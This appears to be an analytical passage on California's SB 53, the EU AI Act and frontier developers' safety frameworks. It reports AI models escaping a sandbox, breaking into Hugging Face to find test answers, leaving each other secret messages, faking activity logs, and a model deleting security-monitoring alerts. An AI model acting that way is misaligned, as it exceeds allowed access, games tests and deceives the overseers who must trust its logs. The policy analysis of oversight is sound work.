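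SB 53 also adds the runs together, because computation used to modify a model later counts toward its threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The total is only 12 percent of that threshold, which is 10^26 operations, so the model falls outside the law however the developer divides the work. If each run used ten times the computation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply. The earlier SB 1047, which was vetoed, would apparently have missed that larger model, because it counted fine-tuning only when the starting model had already passed 10^26.

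Counting rules help only if regulators can trust the numbers, and Ansari found that the thresholds rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders also disagree about which developers SB 53 covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, named five companies the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI as a publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026.

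The same lack of data makes gaming hard to detect. Developers would distil models even if no threshold existed, because small models are cheaper to run, so distillation alone is not evidence of gaming. A cluster of models just under 10^25 operations would suggest gaming, as would records of a training plan that changed after a lawyer read it. But most models have no published figures, so nobody outside the companies can look for such a cluster.

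### The attack on Hugging Face

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident had its first serious test in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

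The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to break out. They then moved through the company's research systems to a computer with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

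METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Pho's article in Mission Local, they found that the agents, copies of the models working without supervision, had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

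SB 53 requires a developer to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The table sets each beside the publicly reported facts.

| What the law covers | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights and no reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A cyberattack without human supervision, but no report of harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
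| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Secret messages and faked logs, during a test of hacking ability |

The last row is debatable. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A regulator could therefore have treated the faked logs as reportable if it also found that they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That would have been hard to judge, because the models were trying to cheat on a test and nobody knows how much such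 behaviour adds to the chance of a disaster.

State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". After the outside investigators published their findings, a spokesperson for the office told Pho that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But if the broader reading is right, OpenAI may have broken the law by not reporting the attack. California's November 2026 lawsuit does not settle the question because it relies on a different statute.

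Part of the gap was deliberate. The committee's analysis lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell reports that the July 2025 draft covered theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that could lead to safety risks, and that a September 5 amendment limited this to cases of injury or death. The New York bill then awaiting signature would have covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. From what has been reported, the earlier California wording on weights would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. But the amendments make it difficult to accuse OpenAI of defeating the legislature's purpose by sending no report, because legislators knowingly chose to require reports of fewer incidents. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI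 arranged the test to stay outside the definition.

Senator Wiener's concession was limited. He told Pho he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, since it gave the state several ways to act. He told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but did not think the work was finished. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was less confident and said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying.

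OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on August 21. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

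The word "could" would remove the need to wait for injury, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. But the proposal fits that attack closely, as new rules with gaps often fit the last accident, and it might not cover other incidents. KQED describes an OpenAI model that escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and Pho mentions a report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI's wording would cover these incidents only if the models exposed someone's confidential information. It also would not cover an agent that broke only OpenAI's own security.

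Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and that one technology executive thought smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the new safeguards. Asking the state to widen the definition may serve OpenAI's interests, but a company intent on exploiting the definition would be unlikely to ask for that. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California had not yet secured.

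### Does the EU Act reach a test inside the laboratory?

The European dispute is about an exemption rather than a definition. The AI Act does not apply to models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

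Yew and colleagues had identified the weakness a year earlier. The research exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could label work aimed at the market as research and development. They also warn that data or models from exempt projects can end up in products. Several defendants in US patent cases tried a similar argument, but failed to persuade courts that the exception for experimental use covered them when they were pursuing revenue.

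The word "sole" is the obvious difficulty for an AI developer, because a company measures a model's hacking ability partly to decide whether it can sell the model and with what safeguards. That purpose is commercial as well as scientific. The exclusion for work before release does not help either if the company already sells the model in Europe. The developer has a stronger case if the model is unreleased and it has not decided to sell it. Even then, a regulator could say that the test became a test in real-world conditions when it reached another company's servers. The developer could reply that it planned a laboratory test and that the escape was an accident.

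Reading the exemption broadly would leave the most capable models unregulated while their filters are off, when an escape could do the most damage. Reading it narrowly would make ordinary experiments subject to the Act, although its recitals say that it should not undermine research and development.

The Commission may soon have to make this choice. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Opening an investigation would not establish a breach. If either company relies on the exemption, that alone would not show avoision, because both had safety reasons to run such tests whether or not the law covered them.

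### Which insiders can safely speak

When the law does not require a company to report a danger, officials may learn of it only if someone inside the company tells them. SB 53's whistleblower clause became narrower in early September 2025. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill that protected both employees and contractors, but the final text does not cover contractors.

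According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53's whistleblower clause protects any employee from retaliation for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. For reports of a danger that breaks no law, it protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also be specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk.

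Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published in the San Francisco Public Press, read the law more narrowly, reporting that it generally protects people only after harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. The Institute's reading fits the text better. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, and does not have to wait for an injury or prove the prediction right. But Winshell's comparison with other industries still counts against the law, which leaves out contractors. Federal rules for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect them, and the expert panel Newsom appointed had recommended doing the same in AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that companies feared that protecting too many people would expose trade secrets and lead to unfair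 use of the protections.

AI companies often hire contractors to red-team their models and run safety evaluations. A developer could reduce the number of protected witnesses by giving its most sensitive tests to contractors, or by writing job descriptions that make few employees "responsible" for the relevant risks. Companies also use contractors to save money or gain expertise, so using them would not by itself prove evasion. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify for protection, and that some long-term, full-time contractors might persuade a court to treat them as employees.

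The narrow definition of an incident also weakens the whistleblower clause. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team had wanted to tell the Attorney General about the Hugging Face attack. If the state's reading is correct, OpenAI's silence would not have violated SB 53. To be protected, the engineer would have needed a reasonable belief that it did, or that the attack broke some other law. A colleague on the safety team could have reported the danger without alleging a violation, but only by linking it to a catastrophic risk as the law defines one. If the company retaliated, the state could fine it up to $10,000 per violation, and the employee could sue for damages.

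## What developers' safety frameworks commit them to

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the law protects the public only as far as the promises in those frameworks go. Some promises are easy to check. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to publishing any material update, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the same document also includes the sentence "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which OpenAI would comply with even if it consulted none.

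A vague commitment is hard to break, so the wording of these documents is itself evidence. Vagueness does not prove bad faith, however, since a company may be vague because nobody yet knows how to be precise.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. The research came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The team turned established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking into 65 weighted criteria, including whether a company states how much risk it will accept. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the passage behind it and explained their reasoning.

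Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere, which makes models for businesses, scored lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The distance between the median and that best-of-everything score varies a great deal by subject:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
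|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Ignorance could explain much of the shortfall in the last row. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic, and even the best passages from all twelve companies reach only 39 percent. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the low scores in the first row, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a chief risk officer or run an internal audit. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Some companies may have such people without mentioning them, but outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it hasn't published.

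Most of the companies attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their biggest decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Several judged their own risk relative to competitors', so the whole industry could become less cautious without any company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies improving their own risk management than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account.

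The percentages depend on a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. The SaferAI team accepts that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. The scores also involve judgement, and they measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is.

### Scores based on the public record

Other researchers have tried to find out whether companies keep their promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the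 end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The zeros establish that the public had no means of checking this promise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor them. The eleven companies may still have guarded their weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged a company to publish anything, and security staff have good reasons to keep their methods private. Some of the sixteen companies also develop few models of their own.

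The commitments also had a gap in scope, because the first seven signatories made promises about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader could have argued that the commitments did not apply to its models, although Wang and colleagues do not report that any company did. For the next group of signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

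The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts had company documents, press reports, test results and answers to a survey that five of the companies completed, all gathered by June 3, 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averaged their grades.

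The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. It failed xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. For safety frameworks alone, it gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI got a D for its published framework, just above the D- given to Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had not published one. According to the Institute, xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

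Anthropic leads both this ranking of frameworks and SaferAI's, but the agreement adds little evidence because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts already had strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

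### From the text to the company

None of these researchers could watch a company decide whether to release a model. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful. SaferAI's method would give a low score to a developer with a two-page framework, even if the developer delayed a launch because one engineer had doubts. Another developer could raise its score by adding the missing sections to its framework without changing its practices.

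Public scores may even encourage this. Stelling and colleagues hope that companies will respond to their assessment by improving, but adding text is usually the easiest response. American companies had a similar incentive when courts began to reward the listed features of a compliance programme. The scores are much better evidence on the narrower question of whether an outsider could show that a company had broken its promise, since that depends mainly on the text.

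Under SB 53, a company can be fined for ignoring a promise in the safety framework the law requires. This should discourage companies from adding empty promises, but it also gives them a reason to put their more ambitious promises somewhere else.

### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework. Anthropic announced that the new document would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

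OpenAI made the same division on May 28, 2026. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws" and names it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI keeps its own approach in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), including where, according to the newer document, "our internal practices go beyond current legal requirements". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

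The two OpenAI documents describe dangerous hacking abilities in very similar words, but they attach different consequences to them.

| | Preparedness Framework (company policy) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal document) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | "High": the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks | "Tier 2": the model does this for small organisations |
| Measures tied to that level | Strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | None specific to the tier |
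| Higher level | "Critical": without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | "Tier 3": the same, almost word for word |
| Measures tied to that level | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | None specific to the tier |

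The legal document contains general rules. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and commits not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not commit there to stop developing a model at any tier. For European purposes, the document is only a public summary of a separate safety and security framework, so regulators in Brussels may have a version that links each tier to particular measures.

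The company policy is also less firm than the table suggests. OpenAI gives examples of suitable safeguards in an appendix but warns that they are not a definitive checklist. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but the company's leaders can reject the advice. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman thought the safeguards against misuse were promising but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

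### Which promises California could enforce

The document that the Attorney General could most obviously enforce against OpenAI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| OpenAI's promise | Where it appears | Could California penalise a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Legal document, and SB 53 itself | Yes, and the dates would prove it |
| Reassess the framework at least every 12 months | Legal document | Yes, from the company's records |
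| Run a set of automated evaluations before deployment | Legal document | Yes, if the records show that it skipped them |
| Not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Legal document | In principle, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Company policy | Probably not |
| If it relaxes safeguards because a competitor has weak ones, admit this and stay more protective than that competitor | Company policy | Probably not |

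The promises that California could enforce most easily concern dates and procedures, while the firmest promise to stop appears only in the voluntary policy.

The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the document's title. OpenAI's own description would support this argument, since it writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the older one for details of how it decides on deployment. OpenAI could answer that it has plainly named one document as its legal framework. SB 53's instruction to construe the Act liberally would help the state, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's framework.

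Anthropic seems to have anticipated this argument. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats, and not as any statute defines it. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks". This makes it harder to present the policy as a framework under SB 53.

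SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers voluntary policies too. If Anthropic claimed in a voluntary report to have a safeguard that did not exist, it could face a penalty. A promise about the future is different, because a company can make it sincerely and later change its mind.

### Careful drafting or a low bar

The companies have respectable reasons for keeping two documents. California, New York and the EU define the risks differently and cover different models, and a policy that tracked every definition would be hard for engineers to use. Anthropic writes that it wants its policy to stay focused on "our most central measures" rather than cover every legal obligation. OpenAI points out that its policy does not depend on a legal threshold for computing power. Keeping two documents also benefits the public, because if a company faced a fine for every goal it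 missed, its lawyers would tell it to publish fewer goals.

OpenAI's legal document is also broader in some respects than its policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold for severe risk is about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI sets no tiers for that risk and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI removed the related category of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

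The less charitable reading is that the choice of binding promises serves the developer, which writes both documents and decides what goes into each. OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the binding one, though nothing in California's law forced it to. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for complying with the EU code and SB 53, shows that a legal document can be more definite. Its August 2025 version defined one cyber tier as a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours, and listed security measures for the developer to have in place before creating such a model. However, METR does not believe that following the template fully would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

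Anthropic's statements could easily lead the public to misunderstand the arrangement. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would make developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties", and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. A reader could reasonably have expected that policy's commitments to become binding. In December 2025, when it introduced the separate legal document, Anthropic still wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", which is true only of commitments in the legal document.

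The practical difference between a voluntary policy and a binding framework can be small, however. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced several unilateral promises in its voluntary policy with weaker ones. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a binding framework as long as Anthropic published and justified it, and Anthropic did both anyway. Whether a framework is binding matters more when a company breaks a promise that it has left in place.

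On the published evidence, neither company has breached SB 53 by keeping two documents. The law set no minimum content for the promises, and both companies say openly what each document is for. The law still works as a transparency measure, since the public can read both documents. The argument that the arrangement defeats the law's purpose is stronger if that purpose includes holding companies accountable for their most important safety promises. If the drafting explanation is right, companies can be expected to move promises from the voluntary document into the legal one as the science becomes firmer. Promises that stay voluntary long after a company has shown it can keep them would support the other explanation.

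### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by editing it shortly before it would apply. An edit that corrects a mistake can look the same as one that weakens the promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they argue that to tell the difference, outsiders need change logs that give reasons.

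In May 2025, Anthropic was about to apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, meant that the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, had to protect against fewer kinds of attackers. According to the policy's change log, the previous version explicitly left only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" outside the standard's scope. State-compromised insiders are staff working under a government's control. The new version left out all state-compromised insiders and, separately, all "sophisticated insiders".

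Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days later, on May 22. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents it as the first model Anthropic released under the new protections.

The next day, Greenblatt (2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*) welcomed the protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He objected mainly to the word "sophisticated", which Anthropic applied to any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. The exclusion therefore depended on access rather than skill. He pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees this covered. If the number was large, the standard no longer addressed many of the people best placed to steal the weights.

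Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" on its page of policy updates and explained it in the change log. It said the biological danger behind ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's refusals on almost any subject, than through theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not greatly affect the risk. For the danger of a model automating AI research, Anthropic's main concern was sabotage by the model itself.

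The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but a single thief who posted the weights online could also give many people a model without safeguards. The timing of the edit, just before a launch, does not show whether Anthropic acted in good faith. The company may have wanted to avoid missing its own standard, or its security team may have noticed that the standard was badly defined only when it had to apply it.

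Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3. It described its decision to apply the standard as proactive and noted that its policy allowed a model to launch "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic needed the edit to release the model, though it still wanted to announce that it had met ASL-3.

Anthropic broke no written rule here, because the new text was in force when it released the model. Whether the edit defeated the purpose of the security standard depends on whether Anthropic's security on May 13 would have met the old wording. Only Anthropic knows that, but a dated internal assessment could show it.

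Anthropic had made another relevant edit about six weeks before version 2.2. In 2023 it had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the change log for version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, Anthropic dropped this kind of commitment because it added "unnecessary complexity". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change when Claude Opus 4 came out. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, although the company's web page of past versions did not highlight it. Anthropic replied that its policy already specified the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and that it had tested the model against them. Those thresholds determine when ASL-4 would apply, but defining the level also requires specifying its protections.

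### OpenAI's change on fine-tuned models

OpenAI's edit of April 15, 2025 was harder to notice. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test copies of its models that it had fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities. A developer that skips this step may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve with more training. In the second version, OpenAI promised to test copies that hardly ever refuse, using its best settings and tools. It mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released".

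A footnote in the new version covers models that OpenAI itself derives from an earlier one. If the earlier model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned or distilled version "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. But a company often needs to test the new model to find such a reason.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping its requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (Fortune, 2025). The change log at the back of the framework reportedly omitted this change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. OpenAI had described the log as a list of "key changes" and did not claim it was complete. But a reader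 who trusted it would have learned that OpenAI was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, and could easily have missed that one of the methods was no longer routine.

OpenAI's general explanation was that it now released models more often and needed tests it could repeat quickly. This is plausible, since fine-tuning a special copy of every model takes time, but it gives no reason to think the omitted tests were uninformative. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. Adler himself was "overall happy" with the update and noted that nobody had strictly required it. Others praised its clearer categories of risk.

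Under the new text, a fine-tuned model could still require a new assessment if the existing one no longer reasonably applied. OpenAI listed letting customers fine-tune a model as an example of a change that could have this effect. In effect, the company replaced a routine test with a judgement, and the Safety Advisory Group has the final say on doubtful cases. The edit does not breach the text, and it would defeat the purpose of the testing only if fine-tuned models turned out to be appreciably more dangerous than the versions OpenAI tested.

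OpenAI also said it expected to revise its promise to halt development. It wrote that Critical models need safeguards even during development, but added that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It now has less time to make that update. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming model Astra, and that it was pausing any internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

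## Disputed model releases, 2025 and 2026

Critics have accused OpenAI and Google of releasing models without keeping their safety promises. Both companies deny it, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of the releases. But the promises and the companies' main answers are public, so an outsider can compare them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards that each level of dangerous ability requires. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, one clause requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and specifies that they are "for large-scale internal deployment". Appendix C.2 describes the standard.

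A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developer or users. These safeguards are meant to stop such a model from escaping the company's control.

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first release the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

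OpenAI was also using the model internally. Automated monitors reviewed the model's actions asynchronously and could not block them. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it has to justify its safeguards.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards it had promised (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow, because the company did not publish its separate legal framework until May.

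OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the clause. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts agreed.

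Four passages in the Preparedness Framework bear on the question.

| Passage | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The clause itself, which has no condition about autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| The description of the risk beside it, where OpenAI discusses models that bypass its sandboxes and monitors "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| A separate rule that a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category needs a report on misalignment safeguards | The Midas Project's, because OpenAI's reading would leave the cybersecurity clause with little to add |
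| Appendix C.2, where OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as one way to meet the misalignment standard | The Midas Project's, because autonomy then affects how OpenAI can meet the requirement, not whether it applies |

The Midas Project's reading fits the whole document better than OpenAI's, and it predates the dispute. Stein-Perlman read the clause the same way in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, but qualified the reading with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the release that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". A lawyer could still defend OpenAI's reading, because the company calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and the only misalignment risk it describes next to the clause involves autonomy.

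The two readings differ most in practice when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, or is safe for some other reason, before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI's reading requires the safeguards only once the company concludes that the model has autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for autonomy. If every developer adopted OpenAI's reading, a company could put off the safeguards by never building such an evaluation.

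OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. Yet it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though OpenAI's own example of such autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction.

The test results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for the previous Codex model. In one of them, it found a key to the network's security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI's definition of long-range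 autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, an ability that simulated networks do not test well.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models, although it rarely acted covertly. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken "safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied primarily on inability.

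How closely the case fits letter-of-the-law compliance depends on the first condition, a plausible reading of the text. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading and found that its internal use was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define, then OpenAI broke its own rule, and SB 53 has no good-faith exemption for that. If a court accepted the reading, the case would come close to letter-of-the-law compliance, because OpenAI's description of the risk makes the clause's purpose easy to identify and, by its own account, its monitors could not serve that purpose.

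The evidence is weakest on whether the omission defeated that purpose. OpenAI saw no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to escape or to sabotage the company's research. Later models attacked Hugging Face in July, which shows that the danger was real but not that GPT-5.3-Codex posed it. OpenAI did, however, announce its interpretation of the rule in the same document as the release that depended on it, which counts against the company.

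### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By the time of its next disputed releases, OpenAI had a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI names four risk categories and writes, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It also promises to "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model.

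OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published no risk tier for any of them. It instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its main objection was that OpenAI had not published an assessment for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules, but that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

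OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

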